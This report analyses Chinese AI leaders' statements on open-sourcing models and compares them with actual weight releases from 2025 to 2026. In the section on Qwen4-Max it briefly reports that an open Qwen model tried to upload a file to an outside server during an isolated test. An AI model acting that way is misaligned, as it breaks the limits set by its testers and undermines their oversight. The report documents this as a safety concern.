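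If Alibaba followed this example, it would give away capable Qwen models and keep control of something else their users need, such as the cloud platform, the tools for managing agents or the strongest model. A company can therefore become the "Android of the AI era" in quite a strict sense without ever publishing its flagship model. Wu did not say what Alibaba's equivalent of the Play Store would be.

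The comparison with Android is also weakest for superintelligence, which might well become Alibaba's most valuable asset. Google made its money from advertising and app sales, so it could afford to give away Android's basic code, which was never its most valuable asset.

### Wuzhen, November 2025

On 7 November, six weeks after Apsara, Wu spoke at the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He opened with the government's plan to spread AI throughout the economy by 2035 and said its goal was within reach.

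He presented the same three stages, but the second was now the transition to AGI, and he thought the world was at the very beginning of it. He also said that superintelligence was still "far in the future", according to the edited transcript in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

On openness, Wu mostly described what Alibaba had already done. He said it had chosen open source from the day it launched Qwen, and that three years of openness had made Qwen the world's most influential family of open models. He connected this to "technological inclusivity", the idea that old people, children, people with disabilities and small developers should benefit from AI. More than a fifth of the developers on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, came from organisations with fewer than 50 people.

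The transcript contains neither the Android comparison nor the forecast that open models would beat closed ones. Wu may have left them out, or the editors may have cut them. The remaining remarks only describe present practice, which makes them weaker than the September commitment.

### The 2026 keynote

Wu returned to Apsara on 22 September 2026 and introduced the phrase "machine thinking". He said machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as humans and will eventually do more than 1,000 times as much, which implies growth of at least 33,000-fold (1,000 ÷ 0.03). Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported that he compared the change to the Industrial Revolution, which turned physical power into something people could buy in any quantity. He expected the same to happen to expert thought, with millions of AI scientists available to every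 specialised field.

Wu compared today's AI coding tools to the electric lights of 1882 because they are useful but mostly replace something people already had. In his view, the products that will define the period do not exist yet, and Alibaba's job is to build the models, chips and cloud that will supply machine intelligence.

Wu also became more specific about how to reach superintelligence. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that he named recursive self-improvement as the route. In this process, the model uses feedback from real use to find its own weaknesses, then designs experiments, builds training data, judges the results and starts again. 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) also attributes this plan to Wu, but describes it as a route Alibaba is still exploring.

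In 2025 self-iteration was the last stage of the roadmap, and the superintelligence it would produce was still described in Wuzhen as far away. By September 2026 Alibaba was using an early form of self-iteration to train models it was already selling.

### The Qwen3.8-Max run

Alibaba's example was Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship at the time. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Qwen's language model work, explained the experiment at the conference, and the industry outlet 锌产业 described his account in *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026).

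The model read logs from internal testing and comments from users to find tasks it did badly. It then set up a process for generating training data, produced the data, designed experiments and worked out what had gone wrong when they failed. It tried the new data on a small model first, and only data that helped there went into training the full-sized Max, so not every idea had to be tested on a huge model.

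The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective cycles. 李 reports that humans had "zero participation" in it. This presumably refers only to the cycles, because people at Alibaba built the system and decided to run it.

The updated model's score rose from 40 to 45 on an index from Artificial Analysis that combines several AI tests into one number. Alibaba (2026) credits both the automated self-improvement run and other post-training techniques (further training after a model has learned from its main body of text), so self-improvement alone may account for much less than five points. The index's tests change between versions, and Alibaba did not say which version it used, so these scores cannot be reliably compared with older ones.

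The run achieved an important part of what Wu described as self-learning in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max improved its own training data and built much of the process for using that data, but it did not redesign its own architecture, which Wu had also listed.

Two other experiments applied the same approach outside training. In one, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software for running a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, to a new Alibaba chip it had never seen, and nearly doubled the amount of work each running copy could do. In the other, it spent more than 60 hours designing one component of a chip, calling engineering software over 10,000 times, and reduced the component's area by 42% without loss of performance. Since Alibaba makes its own chips, a model that improves them can lower the cost of training and running later models.

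施, 祝 and colleagues (2026) report in *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用* that Alibaba is using recursive self-improvement to train its new Qwen models. Qwen 4 was already in training in September, and the company plans to expand Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, up from a little over 2 trillion in Qwen3.8-Max.

Models of that size would suit Alibaba's cloud strategy even if it published them. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights alone would fill 5 to 10 terabytes. Alibaba's newest AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, has 216 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller model would need at least 24 chips and the larger one 47. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve the requirement, but even then most people who wanted to run the models would have to rent the computers.

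### Openness after the 2026 keynote

Press accounts of the 2026 speech contain no statement by Wu on openness. Yicai Global quotes him on machine thinking, chips and data centres, and 澎湃新闻 reports his plans for larger models in detail. 李 reports more than 460 open models released and 3 billion downloads, but does not attribute these figures to Wu. Because journalists leave out much of any keynote, these accounts do not establish whether Wu renewed, changed or dropped his 2025 commitment.

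The headlines show that openness was no longer the news. In 2025, GMT8 Press put the Android comparison in its headline. A year later, Yicai Global's headline was about machines outthinking humans and a powerful new chip, and 澎湃新闻 led with the size of the next models and data centres.

Alibaba was still releasing models. According to 李, the published Qwen3.8-Flash already contains the next generation's architecture, so outsiders can study how Qwen 4 will work before it is finished, though without the trained model. The reported plans for Qwen 4, 4.5 and 5 cover their size and the longer, more complex tasks they should handle, but not whether Alibaba will publish their weights.

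Publishing the weights would not give away the whole self-improvement process either. Qwen3.8-Max used Alibaba's test logs and user feedback to identify its weaknesses, and Alibaba's computers to act on them. Anyone who downloaded the model would have to supply their own logs, feedback and computers. Alibaba could therefore release a model that had improved itself and still keep much of what the next round of improvement requires, much as Google published Android's source code and kept the Play Store.

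## What other Chinese AI leaders have said, for and against openness

No leader of a Chinese AI company is known to have explicitly promised to publish the weights of an AGI. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, has come closest, saying in a remark reported in November 2026 that his company plans to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved. The leaders of Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also publish strong models and talk about AGI, but they have not committed to publishing the weights of an AGI. Robin Li of Baidu argued for closed models throughout 2024 and then changed course.

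### Yan Junjie: open until AGI

Yan was speaking on *Invest in Progress*, a podcast run by Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust that had invested in MiniMax's Hong Kong listing. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 gives his words as 我们打算一直开源下去，直到AGI实现, or "we plan to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved". The podcast was in English, so this English wording is translated back from a Chinese translation. Some coverage omitted the word "plan" (打算). For example, 杨 (2026) wrote in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* that MiniMax will persist with open source until it achieves AGI, which sounds firmer.

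The word "until" leaves it unclear whether the plan covers AGI itself or only the models before it. Yan also said that AGI is too important to belong to one company, country or organisation, and that the users, developers and researchers who helped the models grow should share in the models' abilities. This suggests that the plan includes AGI, but MiniMax could share an AGI's abilities through a cheap paid service without releasing the weights. The "until" remark therefore counts as a stated intention for future models, the third of the four levels.

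Yan's test for AGI requires AI that can develop new theories and a world in which new scientific breakthroughs depend mainly on AI. A model could take over much of the work of AI research and still fail this test if the other sciences lagged behind. So his plan, taken literally, includes publishing models that help build their successors. Liang never addressed this case, and Yan may not have considered it either.

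His main reason for openness is that it helps with research. MiniMax has about 500 people, and outside developers can explore what its staff have no time for. His example was H3, a video model. He said people had downloaded it about 25 million times in the previous month, and had built some 300 open models on it in its first two weeks. The American company fal.ai trained it further into a version that makes five seconds of video in three seconds. Other developers used H3 for live broadcasts that change according to what the audience wants. MiniMax learns from this work what its model can do and what it still lacks.

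Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, gave a smaller example in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Users who asked a Qwen model to remove a person from a photograph found that the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which ruins the image for anyone doing precise editing. Lin said his team would never have thought of the problem, which it fixed in a later version.

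Yan also said that openness brings in business, because companies and governments can run the model on their own machines and keep control of their data. This argument is riskier for MiniMax than it sounds, because business customers supplied more than 80% of its revenue in August 2026 and are also the best able to download the weights and stop paying. Yan's answer, which resembles Liang's, is to make the models so cheap to run that MiniMax can keep its prices low and still earn more as it grows.

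It is far from doing so. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $116.6 million and an adjusted net loss of $293 million, or about $2.50 lost for every dollar of revenue. Its shares had fallen from HK$1,330 to HK$156 by the time of the podcast, according to *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026).

Yan has committed some of his own money to supporting openness. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI* (2026) reports that in a letter to staff on 10 July 2026, he gave up his pay until MiniMax achieves AGI and set aside 1% of the company's shares for a fund to support open-source communities. The shares were worth about HK$550 million at November's share price. The gift makes his support for openness more credible but does not oblige MiniMax to release any model.

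### Openness as protection against monopoly

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, gave a more political reason for openness in late 2025. He told the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke, for *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*, that letting people download and adapt models speeds up progress and stops a few gatekeepers from monopolising the technology. He also said that achieving AGI had been Zhipu's mission since its founding in 2019. He did not say that Zhipu would publish an AGI, although his argument about gatekeepers would apply more strongly to AGI than to any current model.

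Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, went further in a 2026 internal memo, writing that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that real security comes from participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. He wrote the memo shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, which drew on Bloomberg's account of the memo. The article also noted that Zhipu's models had spread around the world because they were free, so the company stood to benefit if his view prevailed.

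"Frontier AI" means whatever is most advanced at the time, so Tang's principle extends to future models. But he said what ought to happen without saying what Zhipu will do, so the memo belongs at the lowest level, praise of openness.

His security argument comes from ordinary software, where many independent reviewers find a program's faults sooner than a small team can. The argument applies less well to model weights. Outsiders can test a published model thoroughly, as CAISI did with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but they cannot read its weights as they would read code. If they find something dangerous, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

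Tang had been much less enthusiastic about the results of openness in January, when he spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. He said that Chinese successes with open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, but that the gap might really be widening, because the best American models are mostly closed. "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good," he said in ChinaTalk's translation. His view that people should have access to the best models is compatible with his view that leading in open models doesn't mean leading the field.

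Some leaders describe the difference between open and closed AI as a difference between China and America. Yan said that America is building closed systems with enormous capital, while China is building a collaborative system through efficiency. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the startup 01.AI, had made a similar comparison in a Bloomberg interview in November 2025. According to a summary he shared, American companies each hope to reach AGI first, crush the others and keep trillions of dollars in profit, while Chinese companies pool their work in open platforms that benefit everyone.

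Lee has an obvious interest in this arrangement because 01.AI adapts other companies' best open models for business customers, so it needs those companies to keep publishing. The national contrast is also oversimplified, since Amazon publishes its Ergo model and ByteDance keeps its best models closed. Neither man's comparison commits a Chinese company to anything.

### Is Zhipu's openness "forced"?

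At the investors' meeting in May 2026, Liang said that a rival also published its models, but that its openness had "a forced feeling" (被迫的感觉), as if it did not really want to be open, whereas DeepSeek did. The labelled copy of the leaked transcript replaces the rival's name with two asterisks. If each one stands for a character, Zhipu (智谱) fits, but so do Alibaba (阿里), Tencent (腾讯) and Baidu (百度). Whoever edited the text left in the names of Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot in a later passage where Liang offers to help them, so the editor seems to have removed the rival's name because Liang was criticizing it.

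If he did mean Zhipu, the description is only partly fair. Zhipu was publishing smaller models in 2023, long before DeepSeek's R1 put pressure on anyone to do so, and Zhang and Tang both defend openness on principle. But Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as adjusting quickly in the months after R1, which suggests that competition strongly influenced how much they released.

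Zhang treats openness as something a company has to find a way to pay for. "Open-source itself, despite its merits, is not enough to sustain a company," he told Thorbecke. He described China's very low AI prices as a stage in the industry's development and expected to bring them back up to "a more reasonable level". Liang's reasoning implies that higher prices would make openness harder to maintain.

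Zhipu also does not release all its models openly. GLM-5.2, which handles only text, is open, but Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the company's latest vision model was not.

Much of the difference between the two companies comes from their funding. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek for years, whereas Zhipu has public shareholders and had to look for revenue much earlier. Liang could therefore treat openness as part of DeepSeek's identity while Zhang had to consider whether Zhipu could afford it. DeepSeek now has outside investors too, so Liang may soon have to consider whether DeepSeek can afford openness.

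### Yang Zhilin: AGI without a promise

Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has strong views about AGI but has not promised in any prominent statement to release it openly. In a February 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he described Moonshot as a combination of OpenAI's technological idealism and ByteDance's business philosophy; both of those companies kept their best models closed.

At AGI-Next in January 2026, he explained why people should keep developing AGI by quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's model. Kimi's answer was that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear should not be allowed to stop progress. This is a reason to build AGI, but it could apply equally well to a company that published nothing.

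Moonshot's promises about openness have been narrow and easy to check. When it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said it would release the full weights by the 27th. The promise covered a single model that already existed, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported it four days before the deadline. Moonshot released the weights on the 27th, along with a technical report and key parts of the software used in training, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

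Krywko suggests that a shortage of computing power gives Moonshot a practical reason to publish its weights. Three days after the launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines and serve the customers that Moonshot could not. For Alibaba, a shortage weakens the reason to publish. Moonshot's reason would weaken if it could buy enough chips to serve everyone itself.

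### Robin Li's case for closed models

Baidu's co-founder made a four-part argument against openness, the fullest of any Chinese AI leader, mostly in speeches to his staff in 2024.

Li's first argument is that open models do not improve the way open software does. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can read the code, fix it and send the fix back, so the owners get free labour in return for giving the program away. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports him saying that large models differ from Linux and Android because users cannot see what is happening in the parameters. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gets much less in return. Li also said that the open models then available were mostly small and had not been tested at scale.

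Li also told staff that staying closed brought in revenue, and that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent", according to TechNode (2024). If he is right, the advantage compounds, because a company with more revenue can buy more chips and train a better model, which brings in more revenue.

Third, Li thought another open model would make little difference. Baidu debated intensely whether to open-source Ernie when it launched the model in 2023, but kept it closed because it expected several other companies to publish models anyway, according to a news report that the forum user tidb狂热爱好者 reposted in *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*.

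In September 2024 Li also told staff that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). The weights are free, but the main expense is the machines that run them. A company that runs its own copy has to pay for its machines even when nobody is using them, while a shared service can keep its machines busy with many customers' work. Liang uses much the same fact to argue that DeepSeek can safely publish.

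Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI researcher, said at AGI-Next that business customers want the strongest model and will pay several times as much for it. If a good model completes eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks and a weaker one completes five or six, the employee has to check all the weaker model's work, because nobody knows in advance which tasks it will get wrong. Yao was not discussing openness, but his point strengthens Li's case. It implies that a company would lose fairly little by giving away its second-best model but could lose most of what customers are willing to pay for by giving away its best.

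Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company 360, called the idea that open models are inferior "nonsense". He was speaking at a forum at Harvard in April 2024, the month of Li's first speech, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024). Later evidence supports him on that narrow point. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index when it was published, behind two closed American models.

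Li also underestimated what outsiders could contribute. They can train a model further and report its faults, as fal.ai and Qwen's photo editors did, even though they cannot correct its weights line by line. His argument about money has held up better, since the best models are still closed and MiniMax and Moonshot are both short of computing power.

### Baidu's reversal and ByteDance's silence

Li changed his position within five months of the September speech. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out, he said on an earnings call that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that open-sourcing the best models greatly helps adoption. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly that June.

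Hugging Face connects the change to Baidu's other businesses, which include Kunlunxin AI chips and PaddlePaddle, a set of software tools for building models. Open models can bring developers to both while Baidu keeps overall control. This is close to Alibaba's reason for openness, and it addresses Li's old objection about money because Baidu earns the money from its other businesses.

Li's reversal shows how quickly a leader's position can change when a competitor succeeds with a different approach. He had argued for closed models in detail and more than once, and there is no reason to think he was insincere. If a closed Chinese model became as successful as R1, the leaders who now favour openness might reconsider just as quickly.

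ByteDance's leaders have made no prominent public argument for or against openness, so we can only infer their view from what the company does. It publishes some of its work, including a model that operates a computer through its screen, a coding model and a set of test questions. It competes mainly through its products, and its Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. With that many users, it has less need for outside developers to spread its models. Liang said he could not see what ByteDance gained by staying closed, but doing so has not hurt the company much.

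### The missing argument about danger

Li's objections to openness were about money and usefulness. He did not argue that a published model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, the objection American companies often raise. Among the leaders who favour openness, Tang addressed security most directly, arguing that openness improves it.

Chinese researchers do discuss the subject. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese report published on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, describes disputes over the value and risks of open models as increasingly fierce and calls for "responsible open-source AI". The most specific warning from any of these companies is DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which Liang has not discussed in public.

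### The statements compared

The levels are the ones defined earlier: praise of openness (1), a description of current practice (2), a stated intention for future models (3) and an explicit promise that covers AGI (4). Claims without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Speaker | Date | Setting | Claim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | Published interview | "We will not change to closed source" | 3 |
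| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026 | Investor meeting, unconfirmed leak | "Our strongest model will probably be open source too" | 3, hedged |
| Alibaba, under Eddie Wu | September 2025 | Company statement | "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen" | 3, but no particular model |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Reported November 2026 | Investor's podcast | "We plan to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved" | 3, with AGI as the end point |
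| Moonshot AI, under Yang Zhilin | July 2026 | Company announcement | It will release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July | 3, for one model |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | January 2026 | AGI-Next summit | Giving up AGI would limit human civilisation | None: not about openness |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Late 2025 | Newspaper interview | Openness stops gatekeepers but "is not enough to sustain a company" | 1 |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026 | AGI-Next summit | "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good" | 2 |
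| Tang Jie | 2026 | Internal memo | Frontier AI should remain broadly accessible | 1 |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | November 2025 | Bloomberg interview | Chinese companies build shared platforms through open source | 2 |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | April 2024 | Harvard forum | The claim that open models are inferior is "nonsense" | 1 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | April 2024 | Internal speech | "Being closed source allows us to make money" | None: argues for closed models |
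| Robin Li | February 2025 | Earnings call | Open-sourcing the best models helps adoption | 1 |

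## Whether the companies' releases have matched the statements

DeepSeek has published the weights of its flagship models since R1, and Moonshot has done so since Kimi K2. Alibaba has published one of its top-tier Max models and kept the others closed, and ByteDance has kept all its Doubao flagships closed. None of the companies appears to have broken a specific promise to release a model, but those promises covered only the next few weeks. Their general promises were vague enough that a company could keep its best model closed and still claim to be honoring them.

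The table covers the main flagship models from January 2025 to early December 2026. It counts delays from the day a model went on general sale, not from any earlier preview, except for DeepSeek V4, which began as a public preview.

| Model | First service | Weights published | Licence, limits and missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | MIT License |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | Same day | DeepSeek itself offered Speciale for only two weeks |
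| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | Within a week | Some of the software for running it cheaply is missing |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No | Smaller Qwen models are open |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | Smaller Qwen models are open |
| Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | No | Smaller Qwen models are open |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 (9 days) | Custom licence; no image or video input |
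| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No | A much smaller Qwen4 model is open |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Same day | Very large products must credit Moonshot |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (11 days) | Came with some of the training software |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 (12 days) | Best open model in early December 2026 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | Text only; a separate vision model is closed |
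| MiniMax models | 2025–2026 | Several | Reported limits on commercial use |
| ByteDance Doubao | 2025–2026 | No | Some smaller, specialised models are open |

### DeepSeek, from R1 to V4.1

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not go closed source, and so far it has not. ChinaTechNews reports that the company still releases most of its weights under the MIT License.

V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, is a better test of his word than R1 because DeepSeek considered it close to the best in the world at reasoning. According to DeepSeek (2025), Speciale rivalled Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then about two weeks old, and reached gold-medal standard in the year's main mathematics and programming olympiads. DeepSeek published the weights on the first day and planned to sell access only until 15 December. After that date, anyone who wanted Speciale had to run it themselves or find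 another company that did. By publishing the weights immediately, DeepSeek gave up the head start that other developers give their paying customers when they delay the weights.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, fifteen months after R1. It has kept publishing models since taking outside investment. It launched an update, V4.1 Flash 1017, on 17 October, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) included it in a round-up of open releases three days later. However, Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line, so this release is weaker evidence of what the company would do with its strongest model.

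Besides its training data, DeepSeek withholds part of the software that makes its models cheap to run. On 2 December 2026 it released the code that DeepInfer uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but an analyst quoted in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) said that several components of the full online service were still missing. One was the distributed cache, which stores the results of earlier computation so that the system need not process the same text twice. In DeepSeek's service on these chips, 97.2% of the input was already in the cache. A company that downloads the weights and the code would have to build something similar to match DeepSeek's costs. Liang's confidence that others would run his models less efficiently therefore depends partly on software that DeepSeek has not released.

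The risk policy DeepSeek published on 3 December could change this record, but its status is unclear. On 4 December, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and relied on copies saved by social media users. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be correcting the text.

According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the same document says DeepSeek would consider releasing models in the middle tier, L2, in stages. DeepSeek could then begin to delay releasing its weights, as Moonshot does, without becoming a closed company.

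### The spring 2026 retreat

In April 2026, shortly before V4 came out, many developers feared that Chinese companies were about to stop publishing their best models. Alibaba had just released its third proprietary model. Thorbecke wrote in a Taipei Times column that this had caused alarm because Qwen accounted for more than half of all open-model downloads worldwide, and researchers built on it more than on any other family.

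She attributed the change mainly to money. Publishing a model attracts attention but does not pay for training the next one. Zhipu and MiniMax had recently gone public and had shareholders to satisfy. Alibaba had reorganised its research team and was looking for ways to cover its costs. A company that kept its best model closed could also escape the price war among Chinese developers, since nobody else could offer the same model for less.

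Thorbecke thought companies would mix open and closed releases rather than generally retreat from open ones. She called DeepSeek's next model the real test of whether the tradition of open releases would continue.

DeepSeek passed that test within weeks. Alibaba was also still releasing smaller open models. Qwen's log of open releases lists a 35-billion-parameter model on 16 April and a 27-billion-parameter one on 22 April, the same month as the closed model that caused the alarm. In May, however, Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max as a closed model. By early summer, the worry seemed justified for Alibaba's flagship models but not for the industry as a whole.

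### The promise on Qwen3.8-Max

On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and promised to release the weights openly "soon". It gave no release date or licence terms, as SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it's second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted.

When Qwen3.8-Max went on general sale on 3 August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights the following week (于, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*). It published them late on Wednesday of that week, 12 August (凤凰网科技, 2026, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*). Alibaba therefore kept the promise it had first made 24 days earlier, and people outside the company could download a Max model for the first time.

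The open version of Qwen lacks some features of Alibaba's paid service. According to its model card, the open version handles only text and always reasons before answering, while the paid service also accepts images and can answer without reasoning first. The two versions also differ in how much text they can take in at once. The card gives the open version a standard limit of about 262,000 tokens but says that users can extend it to just over a million. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* therefore overstated the difference when it reported that the open version did not support the full million tokens.

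The licence is stricter than DeepSeek's. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue ($240 million a year) have to credit Qwen. Moonshot set the same thresholds for Kimi K2. Businesses that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence once they earn more than $50 million a year.

This second condition protects Alibaba's cloud business, because a large competitor would probably have to negotiate before selling the model as a service. A hospital or a bank could still download the model and run it on its own machines.

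Few organisations can do that. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8-Max fill 2.4 terabytes. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published two days later, is about a ninetieth of the size and can run on a good personal computer. The smaller model came with all its features and the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any commercial use. By 16 September it had overtaken R1 as the most popular open model in Hugging Face's history, according to 李. For most users, Alibaba's openness means good small models on generous terms, and they may hardly notice whether the flagship is open.

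The flagship's release still shows that Alibaba was willing to publish a model with some ability to do AI research. In a demonstration that 于 describes, Qwen3.8-Max worked alone for about 125 hours, reproduced a paper on AI reasoning and then tried four rounds of improvements, which added 2.7 points to a mathematics score. In Alibaba's own measurements, it scored 93.0 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research papers, ahead of two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (90.5) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (88.8). Alibaba used a version of the test that grades only the code a model writes, not whether the experiments then give the right results. Reproducing papers is much less than automating AI research, but it is one of the abilities that automation would need.

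Alibaba improved the hosted model soon afterwards. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) describes a version trained further for coding and office work, and later in September Alibaba announced the higher scores that it credited partly to self-improvement. The weights from 12 August predate both the snapshot and those scores. If a company keeps training a model after publishing its weights, the open copy falls behind the paid one unless the company also publishes each update.

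### Qwen4-Max and the return to closed flagships

Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and made it available to all customers five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It did not release the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had ever released. In the roughly 22 months since the Max line began, its newest model at the time had been downloadable in some form for 96 days, from 12 August to 16 November.

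钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another. By 4 December, Alibaba had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about one seventieth as many parameters as Qwen4-Max, under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says the model accepts images and video as well as text.

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max, so size does not explain why the flagship stayed closed. Alibaba cut the price despite its exclusive control, from $2 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $6 to $4.50 per million output tokens. But customers who want Qwen4-Max have to pay Alibaba's price, whereas other hosts could run Qwen3.8-Max and undercut Alibaba, subject to the licence.

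Alibaba may also have withheld Qwen4-Max for safety reasons. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. When Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, it removed data that would have improved the model's skill at cyberattacks and added training against chemical, biological and nuclear risks. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will limit the attack skills of their advanced models to make open releases safer. If Alibaba limited Qwen4-Max's skills for that purpose, it took a precaution for open release but then did not release the model, which suggests that commercial reasons mattered at least as much as safety. Government pressure is another possible reason.

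None of this breaks Alibaba's 2025 commitment to open-sourcing Qwen, which the smaller models are enough to satisfy.

### The other companies

Moonshot has promised dates in 2026 for releasing the weights of two models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and met both. The weights came 11 and 12 days after launch, whereas K2's were published at launch. These delays are short compared with a model's time as Moonshot's flagship. K3 was the flagship for 99 days, and anyone could download it for the last 88. A delay of this length briefly makes Moonshot the only seller, when interest in the model is highest, and has little effect on outside users.

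Z.ai was competing with Moonshot and Alibaba for the lead among open models that summer. It published GLM-5.2 and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two days after Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights. Z.ai has kept at least one vision model closed, and Alibaba left image input out of its open flagship, so each company has published its best text model while keeping some abilities for paying customers.

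MiniMax has reportedly limited commercial use of some of the models it has published. Such limits would let researchers and hobbyists study and improve a model while MiniMax continued to charge the businesses that supply most of its revenue. They are somewhat at odds with Yan's argument that openness attracts companies by letting them run the model themselves, but he did not specify a licence when he spoke of open-sourcing until AGI. MiniMax launched a new flagship, M4, in early December 2026, soon after his remark became public. How and on what terms it releases M4 will be an early test of the plan.

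ByteDance had made no prominent promise against which to test its releases. Thorbecke wrote that it had always kept its models closed, which is true of its Doubao flagships but not of all its models. ByteDance's record has been the most consistent apart from that of DeepSeek, which has favored open releases.

### Do companies publish only while they are behind?

The optimistic reading of this record is that the companies still release their models openly even as the models become more capable. R1 could solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max can work alone for hours or days, and Qwen3.8-Max can also reproduce parts of published AI research. DeepSeek and Moonshot never decided that a model had become too valuable to give away. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed for a year and a half, but it changed course in August 2026.

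A more sceptical reading is that companies publish models while they are behind and keep closed whatever they can sell. A company that trails the leaders loses little by giving its model away, because customers who want the best model will buy it elsewhere. It also gains users and attention it could not get otherwise. On this view, the rise in capability doesn't matter, because the American models improved at the same time. Chinese open models roughly halved their lag at release between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they never caught up.

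Alibaba's two decisions in 2026 fit the sceptical reading well. When it published Qwen3.8-Max in August, the model ranked second among open models on Artificial Analysis's index, two points behind Kimi K3. People could already download a free model of that quality, so Alibaba had little to gain by keeping its own closed. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, having presented it as better at coding than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model.

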